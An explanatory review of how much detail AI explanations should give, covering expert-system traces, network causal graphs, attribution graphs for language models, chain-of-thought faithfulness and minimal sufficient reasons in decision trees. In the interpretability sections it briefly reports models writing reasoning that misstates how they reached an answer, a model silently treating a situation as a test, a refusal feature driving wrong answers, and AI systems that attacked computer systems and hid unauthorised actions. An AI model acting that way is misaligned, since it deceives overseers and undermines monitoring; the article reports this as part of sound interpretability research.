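# How much detail an AI system's explanation should give: scale, granularity and their effect on transparency and trust

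## What scale and granularity mean in an explanation

People who work with artificial intelligence (AI) systems that assess loan applications, contribute to medical diagnoses or steer vehicles often want to know why a system did what it did. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an explanation as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or to the process behind it. Both a single word and a thousand pages of computer log meet this definition. It is deliberately broad, and the report sets separate requirements that an explanation be accurate and that its intended readers understand it.

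How much an explanation should contain depends on who reads it. An operator, who supervises or works with the system and can accept, correct or override its decisions, often needs less detail than a developer looking for a fault or an investigator reconstructing an accident. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a semi-autonomous car that fails to slow for a cyclist. The driver and an investigator could not use each other's explanations. The investigator needs a detailed record of every part of the car's decision-making, while the driver needs to know that the car has not recognised the cyclist and that she must step in.

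An investigator's record differs from a driver's warning in scale and granularity. Scale is how much an explanation contains, counted in causes, steps or words. Granularity is how detailed each item is, ranging from a single computation to a goal in everyday terms.

### One decision at four levels

Take an imaginary drone that searches a hillside for a missing walker. It flies itself, while an operator on the ground watches and can order it back up. One rule governs its descent:

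*Descend if (mist AND low image contrast) OR (person detected AND high confidence).*

There is mist this morning, but the image contrast is good. The detector has identified a person with high confidence. The first pair of conditions fails and the second holds. The drone therefore descends, and the operator asks why.

| Level | What the operator reads | Conditions named |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | Frame 8841; contrast 0.61, threshold 0.30, low contrast false; person score 0.94, threshold 0.80, high confidence true; and so on for every step | Four, with all the readings and comparisons behind them |
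| All conditions checked | "There is mist. Contrast is good. There is a person. Confidence is high." | Four |
| Deciding conditions | "There is a person and confidence is high." | Two |
| One phrase | "Checking on a person." | One |

The items in the list of conditions are coarser than those in the log. A reading of 0.61 against a threshold of 0.30, for example, becomes "contrast is good". Between the list and the deciding conditions, granularity stays the same and scale halves. Mist drops out because, with good contrast, the first pair of conditions fails whether or not there is mist. The two remaining facts settle the decision whatever the weather and the picture are like, so logicians call them a sufficient reason. The final phrase drops the confidence condition and adds the designers' purpose in sending a drone down to look at people, which is not in the rule because the software only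 compares numbers.

The full list of four conditions may well mislead an operator who has never seen the rule into thinking that the mist affected the outcome.

Scale and granularity are separate properties, although both change down the table. Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, distinguished them in a chat interface for an autonomous underwater vehicle. When an operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling up, one version of the reply briefly gives two possible reasons, that the vehicle is taking a GPS fix or that it is moving to its safe depth. Another version gives one reason in more detail, that the vehicle is taking a GPS fix at the start of a survey to improve the quality of the data. The first reply has more items, but they are coarser. The drone's operator could likewise get one very fine item, the detector's score against its threshold, or several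 coarse ones about the person, the mist, the picture and the battery.

*Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) divides explanations of language models into three levels of granularity according to their intended readers. Its standard example of fine granularity is mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, which mainly serves developers and other experts. It counts a plain causal answer to "why?" as coarse.

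### Measuring size

Pacer and Lombrozo, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, distinguish two measures of an explanation's simplicity. Node simplicity, the more obvious measure, counts all the causes in the explanation, while root simplicity counts only the causes that the explanation leaves unexplained. Suppose Billy is tired and losing weight. He might have insomnia and a poor appetite that arose separately, or he might have depression that caused both. The depression explanation has three causes instead of two, but it leaves only one unexplained, while the other explanation leaves both unexplained. Across four experiments, people's preferences followed the number of unexplained causes, not the total. Removing a cause can therefore make an explanation seem less simple if that cause explained the others.

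People also do not always prefer explanations with fewer causes. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports a study of 544 adults. Their preference for fewer causes was strongest when either one cause or two could explain two independent effects. It was modest when the alternative was two causes that together were enough to produce a single effect, as in the drone's descent. The preference reversed under a third causal structure.

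The words in an explanation are easier to count than the causes it gives, but the word count is a worse guide to how much detail it contains. The drone's designers could introduce the term "confirmed sighting" for a person detected with high confidence. Two words would then replace eight, provided that the operator had learned the term. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, call a newly defined concept a cognitive chunk and treat it as a separate type of complexity from the number of lines, the number of terms in a line and the repetition of terms. Their participants worked from short sets of rules about foods and medicines for imaginary aliens, a subject on which nobody has prior knowledge. New concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018),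 which used the same two settings, found that people took longer when a concept had its own name than when the rules spelled it out each time, and that they seemed less happy with the named version.

The remaining measure is reading time, which has the advantage of reflecting the other kinds of size. In the 2018 experiments, extra lines, extra terms, new concepts and repeated variables all increased it. However, Lage and colleagues timed people from when the task appeared until they submitted their answer, so their figure includes working out the answer as well as reading. Reading time also depends on the reader, since an engineer who sees contrast scores every day will read the drone's log faster than a mountain-rescue volunteer.

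### Soundness, completeness and the whole model

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the system did. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), which tested different explanations of a music recommender, splits faithfulness into two qualities that a designer can set independently. Soundness, "nothing but the truth", is how truthfully each part of the explanation describes the system. Completeness, "the whole truth", is how much of the system the explanation describes. Using a few if-then rules to explain a program that adds up weighted features reduces soundness, while reporting only part of the program's reasoning reduces completeness. For the drone, "there is a person and confidence is high" is sound but incomplete, while "it descends whenever it sees a person" is just as short but false.

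An explanation can be sound without being detailed. The reply "the vehicle is doing a GPS fix" is coarse, but if it is true, it is sound by the definition that Kulesza and colleagues give. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, who borrow the term, roughly equate soundness with detail and class their tersely worded replies as low in soundness. Their underwater study therefore mostly varied granularity, and its results should be read mostly as evidence about granularity.

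Whether an explanation is complete also depends on what it is supposed to cover. Beaudouin and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which cover one decision, from global explanations, which cover how the whole algorithm works. The drone's deciding conditions are a local explanation, while the rule is a global one, at least for descents. An operator who has only the local explanation doesn't know that mist can bring the drone down. Global explanations also vary in size. For Beaudouin and colleagues, they range from source code and training data, suited to a lawsuit or an accident inquiry, to a simple overview such as Google's description of how its search works.

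An explanation can be too complete. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026) point out in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* that a complete explanation would report everything the system does, whereas explanations are useful because they simplify. Phillips and colleagues see the same conflict from the reader's side, since a detailed account may be accurate but inaccessible, and a brief one may be clear but unable to describe the system fully.

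### Three tests, and what trust has to do with them

An explanation is comprehensible if the reader can use it to say correctly what the system did, why, and what it would do next. This needs testing, because people can think they understand an explanation when they don't. Lage and colleagues used three tasks. In simulation, participants predicted the system's recommendation from the explanation and the inputs. In verification, they checked whether a given recommendation was consistent with the explanation and the inputs. In the counterfactual task, they judged whether a change to one input altered the correctness of the recommendation.

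For the drone, the counterfactual task is to say whether it would still descend if confidence fell. An operator who has read "there is a person and confidence is high" will probably say no, which is correct this morning. If contrast were also low, that answer would be wrong, because the mist half of the rule would make the drone descend anyway. An operator who has read "checking on a person" has no reason to consider confidence at all.

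Acceptability is whether the reader is satisfied with the explanation and willing to work with the system because of it. Lage and colleagues asked participants to rate each explanation from 1 (very easy to use) to 5 (very hard to use) before they learned whether their answer was correct. Such ratings are a poor measure of comprehension, because in the 2018 experiments satisfaction fell as explanations grew more complex, while participants' accuracy changed much less.

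An explanation is timely if the operator receives it and can read it in time for it to affect what they do. A log that takes ten minutes to read doesn't help during a descent that takes twenty seconds.

All three affect transparency, which is how far the people concerned can find out and understand what a system does and why. Some writers use the word only for finding out. For Beaudouin and colleagues, transparency can mean just releasing information as it stands, which may need further work to make it intelligible. Beyer and colleagues likewise hold that disclosing internal processes does not in itself explain them, since the user still has to make sense of what is disclosed. The drone's log is fully transparent in this narrow sense, though its operator would not call it transparent.

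*Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2024) follows Lee and See (2004) in defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A system is trustworthy if it deserves that attitude. The two are easy to confuse. The paper lists technical competence among the things that objectively establish trustworthiness, but defines it as the user's belief that the vehicle performs as expected, which is trust rather than trustworthiness.

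A clear explanation does not make a system trustworthy. Suppose the drone descends because its detector has mistaken a sheep for the walker. The explanation "There is a person and confidence is high" still gives the actual reason for the descent. Phillips and colleagues stress that the accuracy of an explanation is separate from the accuracy of a decision. An operator who reads the explanation, sees the sheep in the picture and orders the drone back up is showing appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

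### The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s

The difficulty is older than today's AI. Expert systems were programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, and MYCIN, the best known of them, advised physicians on infections and the drugs to treat them. Its developers recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that its explanations grew out of a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe had added a command, RULE, that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. At weekly meetings, the group realized that showing physicians the rule in English would partly justify the program's questions. Randall Davis later turned RULE into WHY and added a second command, HOW.

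*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which MYCIN asks a physician whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, the program displays the rule it is trying to apply, listing three facts it has already established about the organism and what would follow if the infection did not come from the hospital. If the physician types WHY again, the program moves up a level and displays the rule that will use this result to identify the organism. HOW works in the other direction and shows where an established fact came from, which for one laboratory finding was the physician's own earlier answer.

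The developers report that, in a survey of 200 physicians, good explanations were the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation system. The explanations physicians received, however, replayed the rules. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, reviewed the results and found such traces helpful for debugging but of limited value to most users. They included arithmetic, repeated any deduction the program had made twice, and gave a minutely detailed account to users who wanted an overview. Users also had to know the underlying rules to generalise from a trace, and the typical user did not.

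Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, describes a poor explanation from a program that advised on the heart drug digitalis. The program explained its check for a thyroid condition by listing the entries it had added to one internal list and removed from another, and by stating that it had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. Most of this was record-keeping, more likely to confuse a physician than to help, and the explanation never plainly stated that the dose was being reduced. The program also could not explain why a lower dose was sensible, because its programmers had used that knowledge to write the code but had not included it in the program.

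MYCIN users could add a number to WHY to get a higher-level summary. In *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, Wallis and Shortliffe found that people seldom did this, and thought it would be better for the system to recognise on its own when a summary was appropriate. According to Beaudouin and colleagues, research on explanation picked up again around 2016, largely because of neural networks. These learn their internal rules from data, so there is no longer a rule in a specialist's words to print.

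## The full trace of a system's workings

A full trace records every step a system took to reach an output, at the level at which the system runs. The drone's log comes close to one. Its designers named the readings and thresholds, so an engineer can follow frame 8841 from the contrast score to the descent. But the detector's score of 0.94 comes from a neural network, and the log doesn't record how the network computed it. A full trace of that step would be millions of unnamed numbers.

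A rule-based program leaves a readable record of its workings, but the record is often scattered. A neural network's record is unreadable, even though it is all in one place. The reasoning that some language models write out is not a record of their computation, although it seems to avoid both problems because it is an orderly account in plain English.

### Logs whose steps already have a meaning

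Beaudouin and colleagues describe logging as recording certain program actions in a file, just before or just after each one happens. Programmers choose which actions to log, so even a log leaves some out. A log of a rule-based system such as MYCIN can list the rules the system applied and the facts that satisfied them. A log of a planning agent, which searches for a sequence of actions that will reach a goal, can record the agent's goals, the options it compared and the plan it chose. In both cases, people chose the terms used in the log, and each line can be understood by itself.

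Putting the lines together is harder, especially when several programs share the work. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Graph*, describe the problem in mobile phone networks, where separate programs adjust transmit power, share out radio capacity and hand callers from one cell to the next. They all act on the same airwaves, so one program's decision changes the conditions under which another decides. When an alert appears, the operator wants to know which decision caused it. Wang and colleagues work through an example from a simulated network:

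| Time (seconds) | Event | Where the record is |
|---|---|---|
| 240.0 | A new policy gives priority to urgent, high-reliability traffic | Policy messages |
| 294.0 | Cell 10 is carrying heavy traffic | Measurement reports |
| 294.4 | The power program raises cell 10's transmit power | Program's decision record |
| 295.0 | Interference has cut signal quality in neighbouring cell 2 by 1.2 decibels | Measurement reports |
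| 295.9 | The capacity program moves some of cell 2's capacity to urgent traffic | Program's decision record |
| 296.0 | Ordinary broadband in cell 2 has lost 7.1 megabits per second | Measurement reports |
| 296.1 | Alert: cell 2 has broken its service guarantee | Alert stream |

Each program acted reasonably, but their combined actions broke a guarantee. The table makes this fairly easy to see, but only because somebody picked these seven lines out of thousands and put them side by side. In the network, they are spread across four streams. The measurement reports do not show which program acted, the programs' own records typically leave out what triggered an action and what resulted, and the alert gives only the symptom. Sorting everything by time would not help much, since about 670 measurement reports lie between the policy and the alert.

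Wang and colleagues turn the streams into a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by labelled arrows (edges). Each decision is a node, with arrows leading in from the policy and measurements that triggered it and out to the measurements it may have changed. To diagnose the alert, the software follows the relevant arrows back four hops, first to the loss of broadband speed, then to the capacity decision, the drop in signal quality that triggered that decision, and finally the power decision in the next cell. To check whether the capacity decision complied with policy, the software follows different arrows from that decision back to the policy in force at the time.

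The graph grows quickly. Five minutes of a 12-cell network produced 3,820 nodes and 8,216 edges, and half an hour of a 24-cell network produced 45,267 nodes and 96,002 edges. Searching it took about 0.005 milliseconds in every configuration, because each query follows only a few types of edge. A full record's size therefore does not have to delay an answer if the edges are already in place.

Getting the links right is harder, because in a busy network almost every event closely follows another. The software first provisionally links each decision to every measurement it could physically have affected. A model of radio conditions then estimates what the measurement would have been without the decision, and if the difference is large enough, the software marks the link as causal. Wang and colleagues checked the results by rerunning the simulation with individual decisions removed. When they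 relied on timing alone, or on the size of the change, fewer than one in ten of the supposed causes were real. With a typical error in the radio model, 87.3% of the links marked as causal were real, and the software found 86.6% of the real ones. Performance fell to around 50% when the radio model was badly wrong. An operator should therefore expect about one in eight causes marked "verified" to be wrong, and perhaps more in a live network, where radio conditions are harder to model.

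The operator can read a short form instead of the graph. The software fills in the form with the observed facts, the candidate explanations, the judgments that the radio model supports and any unresolved evidence. Wang and colleagues did not test this form on operators.

They acknowledge that in a real network, the software would sometimes have to infer a program's decision from later changes in the measurements, because manufacturers have no common standard for recording decisions. Small differences between clocks could also reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. The graph also doesn't show how each program works internally. If the power program is a neural network, the graph shows what it responded to and what happened next, but not how it chose its response.

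### Neural networks: from activations to a graph

Each unit in a neural network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights that training has set, adds them up and passes on a result, called its activation. The complete record of one output is the list of every activation along the way. A person can do very little with this list, partly because many units respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts.

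*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to turn the list into a readable form called an attribution graph. The researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and used the method on a small research model with 18 layers and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied it to a range of Haiku's behaviour.

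The method starts by building a stand-in for the model. A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produces them one at a time. Its attention layers move information between tokens, while other layers process the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network to imitate these processing layers using a different set of units, called features. Training minimised the sum of the error in reproducing the original layers' output and a penalty for having many strongly active features. The penalty makes each feature more likely to do something specific, such as respond to mentions of Texas. The largest set for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at any one token. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the tokens it makes the model more likely to produce.

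This replacement model is an imperfect copy. For the 18-layer model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it excluded prompts where the original was more than 80% confident. Still, an explanation based on a copy that gives a different answer half the time would not be very useful, so for each prompt they study, the researchers add error terms to correct the copy's mistakes and take the attention patterns unchanged from the original. The corrected version then matches the original's output exactly, by construction.

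The researchers can now draw the graph for that prompt. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of an edge is the activation of the feature it starts from multiplied by the weight that connects the two, and a feature's total input is the sum of the edges leading into it:

*input to feature t = sum, over all earlier nodes s, of (activation of s × weight from s to t)*

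Haiku, for example, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to lead to "Austin". It also contains a direct path from Dallas to "Austin".

This is still far too much to read. At 235 active features per token, a prompt of 20 tokens has about 4,700 of them, and Ameisen and colleagues report that the edges can run into millions even for short prompts. They therefore prune the graph, keeping the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. To measure influence, they rescale the edges into each node, ignoring their signs, so that they add up to 1. Each edge then represents a share of the node's input. Suppose Dallas supplies half of the input to Texas, and Texas supplies 0.4 of the input to "Austin". That path has a strength of 0.5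 × 0.4, or 0.2. A node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output, however long. If *A* is the table of shares, *A*² gives the paths with two steps, *A*³ those with three, and so on, and the whole sum has a compact form:

*B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I*

where *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 while reducing the share of behaviour explained by only 20%. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for one acronym prompt at four settings. The completeness score is roughly the share of input to the important nodes that comes from features still in the graph, rather than from error terms or pruned nodes.

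| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the usual setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The first 27 nodes account for more than half of the total, and the last 99 add only 0.04. A short explanation can therefore cover much of what happened, but the remainder is spread over many small contributions and does not disappear as the graph grows. Some of it is in the error terms, which have no inputs of their own and no interpretation. On another prompt, before any pruning, the researchers could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt's words, and the rest began at error terms.

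Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers finally group similar nodes by hand. They tried automatic grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. In one prompt, three separate features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters in that prompt, so the researchers combine the three features into one box. Pruning reduces the scale of the explanation, while grouping makes its granularity coarser. The loss from grouping is also less well known. Ameisen and colleagues measured what pruning removed but deliberately did not score the final diagrams, which often leave out necessary but dull features, such as those registering that a prompt is about arithmetic.

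Such a diagram is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by changing the model's internal activity. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, activity in the Texas features fell, while the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the path through Texas is real. Across many pairs of features, Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the influence predicted from the diagram and the effect of switching the earlier feature off. Predictions were much less reliable for effects many layers downstream.

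According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained reader can pick out the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes, the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours, and checking it can take longer. They built the method, and their rough estimate, which is not a measured success rate, is that it gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If the failures took as long as the successes, each useful graph would take four to eight hours of work. Each graph also explains just one token, so an answer of several paragraphs would need hundreds of graphs.

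Many of the failures involve attention. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", which was active on the correct answer, but it didn't show how the model had picked 1945 as correct. The model did this through attention patterns, which the method takes as given. In the graph for a request with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. The graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can matter. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which familiar names suppress. When these features are wrongly suppressed, Haiku can invent an answer. The drone's log is better in this respect because it records low contrast as false.

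### The turn away from complete accounts

Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for openly released models. Others have since looked for smaller or cleaner traces. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) search for the part of a model, of any chosen size, that best approximates the whole model's output. In a variety of language models, a small part, mostly early layers, was enough to reproduce the most likely next tokens. This fits the pruning figures, in that reproducing the leading answer takes far less of the network than reproducing the full output.

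Researchers at the company Goodfire argue that the replacement model was unnecessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that the field misread the early evidence for hopelessly mixed neurons, and that most neurons are understandable even in models with trillions of weights. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Using the description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

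If these findings hold up, researchers could study the model itself instead of an imitation, which would remove one large source of error. But even with 92.2% of the activations removed, too many remain for anyone to read, and knowing what each neuron does is not enough to explain why a model gave a particular answer.

Anthropic has meanwhile worked on translating activations directly into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A more accurate reconstruction indicates that the description carried more information. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model was treating a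 situation as a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an article for general readers, presents this as an advance on attribution graphs, whose output is still complex. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being readable or faithful, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings by other methods. Anthropic has also developed a "lens" that reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers, and *Circuits Updates* (October 2026) introduced a more reliable version.

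These tools are narrower in scope than the attribution graphs. They can indicate what a model is representing at one point, but not all the steps between input and output. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear more directly on safety. Anthropic's team made a similar shift a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at different levels of abstraction.

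Lindsey's reasons concern demand as much as technical difficulty. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to obtain. Translation into text is going better, but it is not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and people want to know why. Such an investigation often depends on one fairly specific point, such as what in the situation drove the model's decision, and an investigator can sometimes settle that without a complete account of the model. The teams have not shown that complete accounts are impossible, and Cammarata argues in an essay that the outlook for them has improved.

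### Written reasoning as a record

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, has much of what a reader would want from a trace, because it is in order, uses ordinary words and comes before the answer. It also affects the answer, since the model computes each new token from all the text so far, including its own. But the text shows only the model's outputs, not the computation through all its layers that produces each token. For example, Haiku went from Dallas to Texas to Austin in a single run through its layers and wrote only "Austin".

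Written reasoning can therefore be incomplete, in Kulesza and colleagues' sense, because steps are missing. It can also be unsound, because the steps on the page are not the ones that led to the answer. For example, when Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates the rough size of the total while another works out that the last digit must be 5, and the two combine to give 95. If a model that adds this way then wrote "six and nine make fifteen, carry the one", the working would be easy to check and would justify the answer, but it would describe a calculation the model did not do.

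Lindsey and colleagues traced an example of unsound reasoning inside Haiku. The problem was too hard for Haiku to have plausibly solved, but the model had a target answer from the start. It worked backwards from that answer to find a value for an intermediate step, then wrote the value down as though it had calculated it. This is a single case, but it is direct evidence of the mechanism. Earlier researchers had mostly inferred unfaithful reasoning from outside the model, either by changing the prompt and checking whether the reasoning mentioned what had changed the answer, or by editing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changed.

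A preliminary experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) shows how strongly something can affect an answer without its role being visible in the text. Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions in a set correctly. When the researchers added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would produce. They found that features for detecting harm were interacting with a refusal feature, which kept the model's attention away from the correct option. Turning down the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. A transcript would contain only the question, the worrying statement and a wrong letter, so a reader could not tell whether the model had withheld the answer or got it wrong. Because Haiku answered with only a letter, the result doesn't show how often longer reasoning leaves out a cause.

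A model's written reasoning is most useful as a record when the task is too long for the model to finish without writing down intermediate results. Such tasks are becoming less common. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models do more in a single run, a transcript of the same length records less of their work.

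### Keeping a record and showing one

Full traces are mainly useful to people whose questions nobody can predict. A developer looking for a fault does not know in advance which step contains it. Neither does an accident investigator, who may also be unable to repeat the event. Auditors usually start from a rule and check whether a decision complied with it, so they need both the decision and the rule in force at the time. In the phone network, that means keeping a policy from almost a minute before the alert.

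Keeping a record and showing it are separate duties because they happen at different times. Someone must decide what to keep before anything goes wrong, and whatever the system doesn't store may be lost for good. The choice of what to show can wait until somebody asks, and can vary from person to person. Suppose the drone descends on a sheep. If its owners kept only the log, an investigator will find a person score of 0.94 and no mention of a sheep. If they also kept the picture from frame 8841 and the exact version of the detector, the investigator can see the mistake immediately and rerun the detector to study how it happened.

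Engineers don't have to store every activation of a neural network to keep a full record of its workings. If they keep the weights, the input and a note of any random choices, they can recompute the activations later, apart from small numerical differences, and analyze them with whatever tools exist by then. But they need to record measurements of the outside world when they are made, because they can't recompute them later.

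Beaudouin and colleagues count creating and storing decision logs among the costs to weigh when deciding how much explanation a system should provide. Deleting old entries reduces storage costs, but Wang and colleagues warn that it can remove the early link on which a later chain of causes depends. They suggest summarising isolated measurements while archiving complete chains of decisions, but add that nobody has yet worked out how to do this reliably in practice.

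## Listing the causes of one decision, and how short the list can get

A stored record covers everything a system did, but the person asking usually wants to know about one decision, so software has to pick out the causes of that decision. The obvious full answer lists every causal path, meaning every chain of causes that leads from an input or stored fact to the decision. For a neural network, that list is far too long to read. For a system with explicit rules, the set of facts that settled a decision may fit in a few words, but there can be a thousand such sets, all correct.

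### Counting paths

Take a small neural network in which one input feeds five layers of ten nodes. Every node connects to every node in the next layer, and the last layer feeds one output. A path can pass through any of the ten nodes in each layer, so the number of paths from the input to the output is:

*10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10⁵ = 100,000*

The network has only 420 connections, but reading all its paths at one per second without a break would take almost 28 hours. A sixth layer would add 100 connections and 900,000 paths.

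Attribution graphs avoid the list by adding up the strength of all the paths through each node and dropping the weak nodes. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes a similar sum for self-driving cars. Researchers observe a car and build a graph of the situations it meets, with the probability of each move between them. To measure the car's "intention" to let a pedestrian cross, for example, they add up the probabilities of all the paths from the current situation to that outcome. A passenger can then read that the car stopped because this intention was high.

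Replacing thousands of paths with one number loses information. A high value could mean the car chose its actions for the pedestrian's sake, or just that traffic made the outcome likely whatever the car did. Montese proposes to tell the two apart by also calculating the highest value the car could have reached if it had chosen every action for that purpose.

### The conditions that settle a decision

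A decision tree seems to avoid the problem. It is a flow chart of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision, so any one case follows exactly one path. The drone's rule, written as a tree that starts with the weather, gives this path for the morning's descent:

*Mist? Yes. Low contrast? No. Person detected? Yes. High confidence? Yes. Descend.*

The path has four conditions, although the last two settle the decision by themselves and so are a sufficient reason. In general, if *x* is the case, *f* is the system and *S* is a set of facts about the case, then *S* is a sufficient reason when:

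*f(z) = f(x) for every possible case z that agrees with x on all the facts in S*

All four facts together meet this definition, as the full list always does. The useful kind is a minimal sufficient reason, which stops being sufficient if any fact is removed. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) gives an early definition of such reasons for programs that sort cases into classes.

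Software can find a minimal reason by starting with the full list and trying to delete one condition at a time:

| Condition deleted | Conditions still fixed | Can the decision change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mist | Good contrast, person, high confidence | No | Leave mist out |
| Good contrast | Person, high confidence | No | Leave contrast out |
| Person | High confidence | Yes, if there is no person and no mist | Put the person back |
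| High confidence | Person | Yes, if confidence is low and there is no mist | Put confidence back |

One pass is enough because holding extra facts fixed can never break a guarantee. If deleting the person from the list breaks the guarantee, deleting the person from a shorter list would break it too, so the software never has to retry that deletion.

In a decision tree, each test is easy. The software follows every branch that the remaining conditions leave open and looks for an ending with a different decision. A neural network has no branches to follow. Testing even one set of facts can be hard, because the software has to rule out a different decision for every combination of the inputs left free.

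A minimal reason can be longer than the shortest one. Suppose the drone returns to base if the battery is low, or if there is both strong wind and rain, and all three are true. Deleting the battery first leaves wind and rain, and neither can then be deleted. Deleting the wind first allows the rain to be deleted too, which leaves only the battery. According to *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022), a very simple algorithm finds a minimal reason in a decision tree efficiently, but no algorithm can always find the shortest one in polynomial time unless P = NP. Polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the tree's size. Most computer scientists expect that P does not equal NP, but the question is still open.

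### Unnecessary conditions in decision trees

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, show that the path a case takes through a decision tree is often a poor explanation because it contains conditions that did not matter. Many people regard decision trees as easy to interpret because anyone can read that path.

They first prove that almost all the conditions on a path can be unnecessary. Suppose the drone returns to base if any of twenty fault lights is on. The tree can check only one light at a time. On its longest path, the first nineteen lights are off and the twentieth is on, so the path lists twenty conditions, although the twentieth light alone is enough to send the drone back. Rearranging the tree doesn't help, because some light has to come last.

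They then trained trees on 67 public datasets with two programs, Interpretable AI and Incremental Tree Induction (ITI). Interpretable AI is designed to produce readable trees, and they limited its trees to six questions per path.

| Average across datasets | Interpretable AI | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Paths with at least one unnecessary condition | 32.1% | 46.9% |
| Possible cases that follow such a path | 20.1% | 37.7% |
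| Time to train a tree | 70 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Time to remove unnecessary conditions from the whole tree | 0.06 seconds | 0.29 seconds |

The second row counts every possible combination of inputs equally, so an operator might meet these paths more or less often in practice. Trees that other researchers had designed to be as small as possible were no better. Between 55% and 75% of their paths had unnecessary conditions. In a tree for tic-tac-toe positions, one path had five conditions when two were enough to settle the decision.

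Izza and colleagues worry that an unnecessary condition could distract a physician from the symptoms that matter. Removing such conditions takes a fraction of a second, so there is little reason to show an operator the full path.

The list of causes can get much shorter in deep trees. Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020), in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*, doubt that anybody could meaningfully trace a branch with 50 conditions. In a tree that Izza and colleagues trained on thyroid data, a path with 40 conditions could be reduced to minimal reasons of five or six conditions each. But in another of their trees, a path with 23 conditions could be reduced only to 11 or 12. No further condition can be removed from a minimal reason without losing the guarantee.

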